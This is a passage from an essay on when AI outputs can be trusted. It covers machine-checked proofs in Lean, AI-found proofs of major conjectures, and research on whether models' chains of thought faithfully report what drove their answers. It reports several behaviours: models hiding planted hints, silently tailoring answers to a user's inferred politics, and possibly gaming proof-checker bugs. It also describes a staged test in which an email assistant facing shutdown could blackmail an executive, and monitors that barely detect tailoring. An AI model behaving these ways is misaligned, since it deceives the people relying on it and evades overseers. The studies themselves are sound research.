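A full proof would derive lines 1 and 2 from axioms in the same way. A clerk who had never heard of prime numbers could check line 3 by comparing its symbols with those of the lines above.

Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write formal proofs, uses a richer logic, but proofs are checked just as mechanically. A person or an AI model writes the definitions, the statement and the proof. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a comparatively small program called the kernel checks them. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof, no matter how reliable its author has been.

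Anyone who relies on the result still has to trust the axioms, the kernel and the computer. Experts can read the kernel's code and write a second checker to compare with it. These precautions matter more when a model writes the proof, because a model that searches for anything the kernel will accept might find a bug that lets an invalid proof pass. A person who makes a mistake is unlikely to hit such a bug by chance.

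People also have to check that the formal statement is the one they meant. Lean's natural numbers don't include negatives, so 3 − 5 is defined as 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that some number other than 5 gives 0 when 5 is subtracted from it. The proof is correct, but it would mislead a reader who took the minus sign in its usual sense. A statement can also rest on an impossible assumption. "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" can be proved because there are no such primes.

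The kernel cannot detect either problem, so a person has to read the statement and the definitions it uses. This may be difficult, but it is usually far less work than reading the proof.

### The four-colour theorem

Philosophers argued about computer proofs long before AI models wrote any. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries with a common border have the same colour. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a short proof that mathematicians accepted for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake in it.

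Kempe's strategy was sound. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and consider one with as few countries as possible. It cannot contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, we could shrink that country to nothing, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back. Its neighbours would use at most three colours, which leaves one for it. Every map has at least one country with five or fewer neighbours, so Kempe only had to deal with the remaining cases, and he made his mistake in the case of five neighbours.

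In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken replaced that case with a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. They showed, largely by hand, that a smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then showed that a smallest counterexample could contain none of them, in a calculation that took more than a thousand hours and that nobody could repeat by hand.

Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians who accepted Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem had changed what they meant by a proof. Mathematicians can read through and check a traditional proof, but this one had a gap that only a computer could fill, and the evidence that the computer had filled it correctly came from engineering and physics. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians knew the theorem partly by experiment.

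Tymoczko illustrated the worry with a story about mathematicians on Mars. One of them, Simon, proves many remarkable theorems, then starts to announce results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow. The others accept them, and "Simon says" becomes a recognized step in a proof. He thought an appeal to a computer has the same form. Any extra trust it deserves comes from better evidence that computers are reliable.

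Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused what a proof *is* with how people find out whether they have one. Teller argued that a proof nobody can survey is still a proof. Mathematicians want surveyable proofs so that they can check them, and a computer gives them another way to check.

Teller seems right about the concept of proof, and Kempe's paper supports his case, because mathematicians could survey every line of it and still missed the error. But Tymoczko was right that people's confidence in the theorem depended on a machine's reliability. In 2005 Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean, accepted Georges Gonthier's version of the whole proof. Confidence in the theorem still depends on a machine's reliability, but to a much smaller extent. A sceptic now has to trust a general-purpose kernel that many other people use and examine, instead of a program written for this one problem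 and hundreds of pages of checking by hand.

This also answers part of the worry about Simon, because his colleagues can stop relying on him if he has to write his proofs in a form that a checker can verify.

### Proofs that AI models found

In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any smooth space that matches a four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. A four-dimensional sphere is like an ordinary sphere, except that giving a position in any small patch takes four coordinates instead of two.

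GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) uses the function y = x³ to explain the difference between continuous and smooth matchings. The function pairs the points of two lines continuously in both directions, but the pairing is not smooth both ways because the inverse, the cube root, has a vertical tangent at zero. The two lines still match smoothly if we pair each number with itself. A proof that refutes the conjecture therefore has to exhibit a space and rule out every smooth matching, since another matching might work where one fails.

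Topologists can show that two spaces don't match smoothly by using an *invariant*, a property that is the same for any two spaces that do. OpenAI's lead paper uses an invariant based on Khovanov homology, a theory that began with knots. The proof in Lean instead counts "monopoles", which are solutions to equations from physics. It establishes one counterexample, which is enough to refute a claim about every such space. GeekRadar reports that the Lean proof uses only Lean's standard axioms and leaves no step unproved.

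Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, welcomed both routes, since the lead paper builds on lasagna modules, which Morrison had helped to define. The lead paper's route had no Lean proof yet, so Morrison posted a plan for one and invited readers to set their own AIs to work on it. Others examined the statement of the theorem. Go Check Yourself (2026), in *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof*, starts by asking whether the theorem in Lean matches the usual conjecture without hidden assumptions, a question an auditor can ask without knowing anything about the model.

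In the 3SUM case, people did more with a model's proof than check it. Computer scientists had long conjectured that no algorithm could solve the problem in substantially fewer than n² steps. An Anthropic employee asked a version of the company's model, Claude, to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. Claude instead found an algorithm that refuted the conjecture, in a session of 16 million tokens (the word fragments such models produce) with no human input. Anthropic passed the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who simplified, strengthened and extended it.

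They can explain why the new algorithm works. The central task is to multiply two tables of numbers, one tall and thin and the other short and wide, when only some entries of the result are wanted. The obvious methods are to compute the wanted entries one at a time or to compute the whole result. Don Coppersmith's 1982 method repeatedly splits the multiplication into smaller ones. The new algorithm skips every small multiplication that doesn't contribute to a wanted entry, and it saves work because the wanted entries share so many of the rest. Researchers had already shown that a fast method for this task would give a fast method for 3SUM, which they had meant as evidence that the task was hard.

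The new running time is about n^1.9992. For a million numbers, the formula reduces the time by about 1 per cent, but Alman and Vassilevska Williams warn that the constants it leaves out are enormous, so nobody will use the algorithm to save time yet. The two researchers also found slightly faster versions with Claude's help, but left them out because they were much more complicated. After the researchers had finished writing, another Anthropic model proved the main results in Lean, along with the earlier results they depend on.

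Machine-checked proofs also have practical uses, because engineers can state formally what software must never do. Suppose a model proves that a program cannot crash with a memory error if it runs on a single thread and its input stays below a set size. An engineer can rely on the checked proof without trusting the model, but has to notice both conditions.

### Correct but not understood

Someone can check that 83 and 97 are factors of 8,051 by multiplying them. This is a complete certificate of the answer, but it teaches her very little else and doesn't help her factor other numbers. She learns more if she notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7². A difference of two squares, a² − b², always equals (a − b)(a + b), which gives 83 and 97 immediately. She can then use the same method to factor 9,991, which is 100² − 3², as 97 × 103.

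Many mathematicians care more about this kind of insight than about the answer. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis recalls Bill Thurston's reply to an undergraduate who wondered what someone who was no Gauss or Euler could contribute. Thurston answered that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. He had earlier attributed the dispute over the four-colour theorem to people's desire to understand why it was true, and thought doubts about its truth had little to do with it.

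In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, criticised AI companies in a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, the solution of a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified for years until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that companies will produce solutions faster than people can do that work. Mathematicians could then have more true statements but fewer ideas.

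Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agreed with much of this but objected to the ranking. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, others understand in order to solve problems, and Gowers did not want to call either temperament wrong. He also gave an example that supports the medallists. At about the age of 11, he tried to prove part of Fermat's Last Theorem, that two positive cubes never add up to a cube. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those:

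- Cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- First differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
- Second differences: 12, 18, 24
- Third differences: 6, 6

He noticed that repeated differences of nth powers always end in a constant. Although he did not prove the theorem, he understood the topic much better when he met it later at school. A machine's proof would have settled his question, but he might well not have discovered the pattern himself.

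Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), answered that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully understood. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can absorb. On this view, a verified machine proof gives mathematicians another result to use. That is a fair description of how mathematicians use results, but a mathematician who borrows a colleague's theorem can usually ask somebody about it. With a machine proof, she may at first have nobody to ask, except perhaps the model.

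In the same publication, M. Levent Doğan accepted that knowing a theorem is true differs from understanding why it is true, and blamed mathematicians as well as companies. He argued that universities have judged people by their lists of published results for decades, so it is odd to object when machines become efficient at producing results.

In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) points out that a computer could list theorems for ever by applying rules to axioms, and nobody would call that the goal of mathematics. Even if a machine chose interesting questions and wrote beautiful explanations, people would still have to study those explanations to understand the mathematics. Litt concludes that the need for human mathematicians will grow, though their profession will change. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász similarly argues for protecting people's ability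 to understand mathematics, but not for keeping problems unsolved to preserve a familiar way of working.

Economists may face the same choice. In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, Cowen (2026) expects that fewer of them will keep the basic insights of their subject in their heads once a machine can give them the right answer on request. He finds this disturbing but expects the benefits to economics to be enormous.

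How much people can understand from a machine proof probably depends on the proof. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that research on how programmers understand code might help, since proofs and programs are closely related. A programmer who has to change a program needs to know what each part is for, and a mathematician who wants to adapt a proof has a similar need. A kernel accepts a tangled proof as readily as an elegant one, so optimizing a model only for acceptance favors clarity no more than the search that produced Thompson's circuit did. People were able to extract an idea from the 3SUM algorithm, but it took two experts in the field, one of whom had helped to build the network of results around the problem.

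### Discovery and justification

People can accept the 3SUM algorithm without knowing how Claude found it. Philosophers of science have long separated the *context of discovery*, in which someone comes up with an idea, from the *context of justification*, in which people establish whether it is right. A chemist who gets an idea from a dream still has to test it in the laboratory.

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), the philosopher Eamon Duede used this distinction to explain why philosophers worry about opaque networks while many scientists use them happily. A network's opacity is a serious problem if a scientist gives its output as her reason for believing something, but it does not weaken her justification if the network only suggests where to look and she then justifies the idea by other means.

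One of Duede's cases comes from the study of knots. Mathematicians describe a knot by algebraic quantities, such as a whole number called the signature, and by geometric ones, such as the volume of a certain space around it. In 2021 researchers at DeepMind, working with Juhász and other mathematicians, trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. It did so far better than chance, which suggested a connection that nobody had known about. The researchers measured how strongly each input affected the predictions and found that three mattered most. From these they calculated a quantity they called the slope, and conjectured that for every knot

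|2 × signature − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. They found counterexamples, corrected the formula and proved the corrected version. If someone deleted the network tomorrow, the theorem would be no less secure.

Opacity can still matter during discovery. The mathematicians might not have found the formula without seeing which inputs the network relied on. An opaque source of ideas can also waste a lot of time, because people have to investigate its bad suggestions along with the good ones. In 2018, for example, scientists trained a deep network to predict where aftershocks follow large earthquakes, and it easily outperformed a standard method. A year later, another team showed that a formula with two adjustable numbers did equally well.

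### Questions that have no certificate

Duede's argument requires some other means of justification. Mathematics has unusually many because, as King (2026) observes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, people establish mathematical claims by proof rather than physical experiment. A claim about the world usually needs new empirical evidence, which the person deciding may not be able to get in time.

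Some diagnoses are easier to check independently than others. If a program reports that a patch on a scan is a tumour, a surgeon can take a sample and have it examined under a microscope. This is a good check, but it costs money and carries some risk, and the sample may miss the tumour. Doctors will not do it for everyone the program clears, so they may never learn of the tumours the program missed.

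The hospital's diabetes program makes forecasts, which are harder still to check. No evidence available today could prove that a particular woman will develop the disease within a year. Her doctor can wait to find out, but by then it would be too late to prevent the illness. If the doctor treats her and she stays well, nobody can tell whether the treatment worked or the forecast was wrong. A single outcome also can't show whether a forecast gave the right probability. If a program forecasts a 70 per cent chance of rain and the day is dry, that probability may still have been correct.

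Judgements of character may be the hardest answers to check separately. If a court refuses bail because a program classifies a defendant as dangerous, nobody can observe how the defendant would have behaved on release, which could have shown that the program was wrong. People also disagree about what "dangerous" means, so there is no agreed claim to check, let alone a proof of it.

For questions like these, a system can offer at most part of a certificate. When the diabetes program flags the woman, it might cite her rising blood-sugar results. Her doctor can confirm the rise in her record, but rising results only make the disease more likely and do not establish that it will come within a year. The doctor also cannot tell from the record whether those results contributed to the flag.

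## Do a model's stated reasons match what produced its answer?

When the doctor asked the hospital's diabetes program why it had flagged her patient, its explanation listed the woman's weight and her father's illness, neither of which had affected the output. Current language models, the programs behind chatbots, can also give reasons after the fact, but they often write out a line of reasoning before they answer. This text, which researchers call a *chain of thought*, is sometimes pages long.

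A language model produces text one token at a time, computing each token from the text so far, including what it has already written. If it writes "17 × 6 = 102" halfway through a problem, its later steps can use the 102. A chain of thought can therefore help to produce the answer, which an explanation given afterwards cannot. But the chain of thought need not include everything that affects the answer, because the model does a great deal of arithmetic between one token and the next, and some of it may affect the answer without appearing in the text.

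A chain of thought is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the model's answer. Nobody can tell whether it is faithful just by reading it, because an unfaithful one can also be plausible. Researchers therefore set up cases in which they know part of what produced the answer because they put it there.

### Planting a hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the usual method in 2023. Researchers give a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A. They then ask again, adding a hint that favours a wrong option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." If the model switches to C and its chain of thought argues for C without mentioning the hint, they count the chain of thought as unfaithful.

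The method assumes that the hint caused the switch, which is usually but not always true. Suppose a model gives a different answer to 6 per cent of questions when rerun without the hint, and these changes are spread evenly over the other three options. About 2 per cent of its answers will then move to C by chance. If 20 per cent move to C after the hint, the hint didn't cause roughly a tenth of those switches, and a chain of thought that doesn't mention it may be faithful.

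Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* used the method, adding six kinds of hint to questions from two standard tests, one covering many academic subjects and the other graduate-level science. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25 per cent of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates of acknowledgement a little before they levelled off.

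In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

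DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this test, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's. Young suggests the score may be higher because the new hints were more explicit, the model had changed, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The rate evidently depends on the test as well as the model.

The measured rate of faithfulness also depends on the scoring method. Young scored the same cases a second way, which counted a chain of thought as faithful if it contained telltale words such as "professor" and sent the rest to a panel of three other models. This raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent.

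| Hint | Claude as judge | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's hidden data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap between the two methods is widest when the hint is a professor's opinion. A chain of thought can mention the opinion and then present the answer as if it followed from chemistry alone. A keyword search will count this as faithful, but a judge who asks whether the answer depended on the opinion may not. This is again a problem of construct validity, because the two methods measure different things under the same name.

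Users often see only the final answer, which mentions the hint much less often than the chain of thought does. By a rough keyword count, the hint came up in about 87.5 per cent of the models' chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young describes this as systematic suppression, but a short answer omits most of the reasoning anyway, and nobody had asked the models to list their influences.

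Models with private weights have the same problem. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), adding wrong hints to medical questions reduced the accuracy of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two almost never did. A doctor who included a colleague's mistaken guess in her question could therefore receive a fluent medical argument for it, with no sign that the guess had influenced the answer.

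### Hints the user did not write

A model working as an agent also reads emails, notes and search results through software tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether models acknowledge influences from such sources. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model can find out whether the user is liberal or conservative. This information arrives either in the user's message or through a tool, and is either summarised plainly or left for the model to infer from raw material such as emails.

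The researchers looked at answers that took the user's side, and measured how often the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer. If F is the share of all answers that follow the user's preference and S is the share of *those* that state the decision, then the share that follow it silently is

F × (1 − S).

Suppose 50 of 100 answers follow the preference, and the model says so in 20 of those 50. Then F, the share of answers that follow the preference, is 0.5, and S, the share of those in which the model says so, is 0.4. The silent share, in which the model follows the preference without saying so, is 0.3 of all answers. The analysis included only cases in which the model took no firm position without the information, to avoid counting opinions it would have given anyway.

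All 15 models tested stated the decision less often when the information came through a tool than when it came from the user's message, and less often when they had to infer it. With identical wording, the source made a difference of 8 percentage points for one model and 77 for another. Asking the models to say where each piece of information came from reduced the difference between the two sources in silent tailoring (adapting an answer to the information without saying so) for seven models and increased it for four. In some of the seven, the difference shrank mainly because silent tailoring to the user's message became more common.

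Gema and colleagues then tested whether a second model, GPT-5.6-Luna, could detect the tailoring. Given one tailored and one untailored answer, it would rate the tailored one as more suspicious about 71 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Letting it also read the chain of thought improved this by at most two percentage points, and had no clear effect when the information came through a tool. A weaker monitor gained slightly more from the chain of thought but did worse overall. For this kind of influence, an inspector could therefore learn little from the models' written reasoning beyond what was already in their answers.

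### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. An explanation can leave something out without being false. A model's computation involves an enormous number of parallel steps, and any account of it in sentences has to omit nearly all of them.

The researchers applied other measures to chains of thought that had failed a hint test. In one, they replaced the whole text with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had been helping to produce it. The answer changed in 60 per cent of cases for one small model and one type of hint, but the rates were often much lower. The researchers also had models answer the same question many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains of thought would mention it was close to 90 per cent for one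 model, but below 50 per cent for two others. When the hint was in hidden data or a visual pattern, repeated attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention.

The 90 per cent figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If each chain of thought mentions the hint with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶.

This is already 89 per cent when p is 0.13. The model would be able to mention the hint, but a reader of a single explanation would learn of it about one time in eight.

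The test with three dots has a different weakness, because a text can help produce an answer without describing why the model gave it. Suppose a colleague's note suggesting diabetes leads a model to write a paragraph that stresses the patient's weight and ignores the evidence against the diagnosis. Deleting the paragraph may well change the final answer, but a doctor who reads it would still not know that the note influenced its content. Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a hint does not prove that a chain of thought is worthless. But calling the explanation incomplete does not make it safer to use if the omitted item would have changed the reader's decision to rely on the answer.

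### How Claude added 36 and 59

In hint tests, researchers infer the reason behind a model's answer from how the answer changes. They can sometimes examine that reason more directly. For example, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) follows the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps.

Children learn at school to add the units first: 6 + 9 = 15, so they write 5 and carry 1, and then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, which gives 95. The model instead used two parallel routes through its network, one to estimate the sum and the other to find its last digit exactly. It then combined the results. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so an estimate of "somewhere from 88 to 97" and a last digit of 5 are enough to give 95.

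When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1. This is a good supporting reason, because anyone who follows the method can confirm that the sum is 95, but it is wrong as an account of the operative reason. Anthropic suggests that the mismatch arises because a model learns to explain addition from text in which people explain it, but has to learn to do addition internally without such examples, and training does not push the two to agree.

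The same model explained another answer more accurately. Asked for the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it had used the square root of 64, and the researchers found that step inside the network. But when asked for the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, and the researchers found no trace of one. When a user suggested a final answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from it. For example, if the last step is to multiply the cosine by 5 and the user suggests 4, a model can reach 4 by setting the cosine to 0.8.

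Anthropic warns that the tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short questions, and may introduce distortions. A calculation may therefore have happened even if the method finds no trace of it. The finding that the model used two routes to add is better supported than the finding that it did not calculate the cosine, because in the addition case the researchers found a mechanism that accounts for the answer.

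### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied why a model might be able to describe some of its steps correctly but not others. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they looked for the parts of an activation that a model could put into words, using a method they called the Jacobian lens. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Let **h** be the activation at some layer while the model processes one token. If a researcher slightly changes one number in **h**, the change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activations for that token and later ones. The model uses each final activation to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A Jacobian is a table that gives the effect of each number in **h** on each number in a final activation.

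A Jacobian for a single text would mix up what the model could say in general with what it happens to be saying there. The researchers therefore averaged over a thousand texts, and over every pair of an earlier position t and a position t′ at or after it:

J = average of ∂**h**(final, t′) / ∂**h**(layer, t).

To read an activation, they multiply it by J and apply the model's own last steps:

lens(**h**) = softmax(W · norm(J**h**)).

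Here *norm* rescales the numbers, W converts them into a score for each token, and *softmax* turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The tokens with the largest shares are the ones this activation makes the model more likely, on average, to produce now or later.

Two numbers and two words are enough to show the calculation, if we leave out the rescaling. Suppose that, on average, the score for "spider" rises by 0.5 for each unit of the first number and by 1 for each unit of the second, while the score for "ant" rises by 1 for each unit of the first and does not depend on the second. For the activation (1, 2), the scores are

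- spider: 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2.5
- ant: 1 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 1

and softmax turns them into shares of about 82 and 18 per cent. Each word thus has its own direction among the activations, here (0.5, 1) for "spider" and (1, 0) for "ant". The J-space consists of the activations that someone can build by adding together positive amounts of a few such directions, usually no more than 25. Most activations lie outside it, but each has a part that lies within it.

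The researchers tested whether the model uses these directions. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answered 8, and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and changed nothing else, Claude answered 6. Across 50 questions with a similar unstated middle step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the swapped-in concept 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

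What the model says about its own processing seems to depend heavily on the J-space. When researchers told Claude to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped it for "rugby", Claude named rugby. They also split the model's representations of various concepts into two parts, one inside the J-space and one outside it. The part inside accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of a representation's variance. Swapping that part for another concept's brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest.

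### What goes on outside the J-space

At a typical point in the middle layers, about 25 of the word directions are active. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that these never account for more than a tenth of the variance in the activations. Activations that vary a lot may have little effect on the answer, and ones that vary little may have a large effect, so this estimate does not show that nine-tenths of the model's reasons can't be put into words. To find out what the rest of the network can do, the researchers removed the ten most active word directions at each token across a range of layers, excluding those for words the model was about to write.

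Claude remained fluent. Even with the heaviest version of this treatment, it did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, on judging whether a text was positive or negative, and on finding answers in a passage. It lost nearly all its ability to answer questions that required an unstated middle step. Its scores for translating, summarizing, completing analogies, writing sonnets and answering general-knowledge questions without multiple-choice options fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5. The general-knowledge result seems to conflict with Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which states that recalling simple facts does not involve the J-space.

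Claude's performance on school mathematics problems suffered less when it could write out its working. The researchers suggest that it stores on the page what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. If so, a chain of thought for a many-step problem may record real intermediate results because the model needs them written down.

Their experiments with foreign languages and line lengths bear most directly on stated reasons. In one, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. Claude then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, but wrote in Spanish when asked to continue it. In another, Claude continued a text with lines of a regular length, which requires some count of the characters, yet no number appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared there, and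 Claude answered 46. Replacing the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties made it answer 65 but did not affect where it broke the lines.

The same information can therefore affect what a model does through one route and what it says through another. Normally the model's action and its report agree, so the report is true. But a true report does not show that the action depended on what the model reported, and an intervention can make the two disagree. The addition case may be similar. In a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at later and later layers of another Claude model. Perhaps a model can correctly report the results it passes from one step to the next, but not how it carried out each step. Nobody has yet tested this by applying the lens to a model's explanation of its own addition.

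Researchers can also use the lens to test a particular stated reason. In one staged scenario, an email assistant learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71 per cent of them it wrote that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it wrote this in 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. Recognizing the test was therefore one reason it behaved well. In the other 167 runs it still refused, usually saying that blackmail is wrong.

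### Limits and criticisms

The lens can name only concepts that fit in a single token. "Prompt injection", a type of attack on a model, shows up as two separate words that the reader has to put together. The output is also an unstructured list. It might contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related, so it falls well short of a reason. Other methods, such as natural language autoencoders, produce whole sentences but need more computation and are more likely to produce invented content. Gurnee and colleagues add that some readings make no sense to them, and that they cannot tell whether the first third of the network contains nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails there. They also cannot predict which tasks will use the J-space. A harmful habit could be so well practised that it bypasses the J-space, so they do not claim that monitoring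 it is enough to keep a model safe.

The paper compares the J-space with the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists use to explain consciousness. In this theory, the brain does most of its work in separate, unconscious processes, and people are conscious of the few things that become available to many of these processes, including speech, at once. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, welcome the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* but question how far it goes.

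Dehaene and Naccache point out that 25 concepts is a lot for a workspace, since most estimates for human working memory are three or four. The number may be inflated because "whale", "fish" and "ocean" can all be parts of one idea. Later tests with lists of unrelated words support this, as about six words were present at once across the layers and only one or two in any single layer. In people, information also enters the workspace abruptly, in an all-or-nothing way. The first draft did not show this for the J-space. An experiment added later found a sharp switch between two interpretations of an ambiguous word, but Dehaene and Naccache still say that the effect "remains to be fully demonstrated". The model also lacks a body, lasting memories of events, and the self-sustaining activity found in brains.

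These criticisms don't undermine the finding that Claude's reports depend on a small part of its activations, but they are reasons not to assume that the reports are as good, or as bad, as a person's.

### People's explanations of their own choices

People's stated reasons don't always match what produced their choices either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but no one gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

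Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgements, and that when asked for a reason, they give one that seems plausible by the standards of their culture, much as an outside observer would. Their evidence was that observers who only heard a description of an experiment often gave the same explanations as its participants. In Anthropic's account of the addition case, the model similarly repeats the explanation that people usually give.

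In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials the researchers used a conjuring trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants missed most of the swaps, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Some cited details, such as earrings, that appeared only in the photograph they had rejected. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

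Critics have disputed how much these experiments show. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers may have chosen stockings by apparent quality, as they said. If people examine the pairs from left to right and switch whenever a new one seems at least as good as the best so far, they will tend to end up with one on the right. Position would then matter only through the order of inspection. The objection resembles Zaman and Srivastava's because it treats the shoppers' explanations as incomplete rather than false.

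K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon had earlier argued that the quality of a report depends on how researchers obtain it. People who think aloud while solving a problem can report what they are attending to quite accurately, but they do worse when asked afterwards why they did something. Choice blindness may be partly due to poor memory for similar faces, low stakes and a reluctance to contradict the experimenter. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment, but first had a trained interviewer help some participants recall in detail how they had chosen. These participants noticed about 80 per cent of the swaps.

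So people have some access to their reasons, particularly for slow, deliberate thought, but in other cases they invent reasons without noticing. Dehaene and Naccache think the J-space may have a similar limitation, but say this is not yet well documented. No shopper mentioned the position of the stockings, while many models mention most hints, but these rates shouldn't be compared directly because a hint is written text, unlike a position effect.

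### Is it a double standard to ask more of machines?

John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues argued in 2019 that demanding faithful explanations from machines may be unfair if people's explanations are often wrong too. Courts expect a judge to give reasons in terms of facts, laws and aims, not to describe what happened in the judge's brain. These reasons can be sincere and still omit a bias that affected the decision. Zerilli and colleagues concluded that demanding a full account of an algorithm's inner workings sets an unrealistically high standard, and that the kind of explanation people ordinarily give should generally be enough.

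A complete mechanical account of a model's answer would be too much to ask. It would also be of little use to a doctor, who could no more survey it than she could a climate model. But that doesn't mean she should accept a model's stated reasons on the same terms as a colleague's. She can interpret a colleague's reasons better because she knows from experience which pressures distort human judgement and roughly when to doubt people. The addition case shows how badly this experience can mislead her about a model. A person who explains carrying the 1 has almost certainly learned to do it, but the same explanation from a model doesn't show that the model added that way.

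Another difference, noted by the philosopher Uwe Peters, is that people often try to live up to the reasons they give. A manager who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience has some incentive to apply the same rule to the next applicant, partly because others can accuse her of inconsistency. Giving the reason therefore helps to make it true. A model's reply to one user doesn't change its weights, so it need not affect how the model treats the next user, though developers can train models to act on the principles they state.

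Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in 2022 that some situations, such as automated transport, justify holding algorithms to a higher standard than people. Scale is one reason for this. A judge's hidden bias affects the cases in one courtroom, and other judges may have different biases. If thousands of hospitals use the same model, the same hidden influence will operate in all of them, and comparing hospitals won't reveal it.

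The comparison with people also leaves out how little institutions rely on stated reasons when the stakes are high. Judges must withdraw from cases that involve their relatives, however sincerely they promise to be fair. Examiners mark scripts without seeing the names. Researchers have sent employers identical applications under different names and found discrimination, using essentially the same method as a hint test on a model.

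Such tests are much easier to run on a model than on a person. The hospital can submit the same record twice, with and without a colleague's note, and see whether the diagnosis changes. A doctor who has read the note can't reassess the record as if they had never seen it. Asking for this evidence from a model holds it to the same standard that careful institutions already apply to people.

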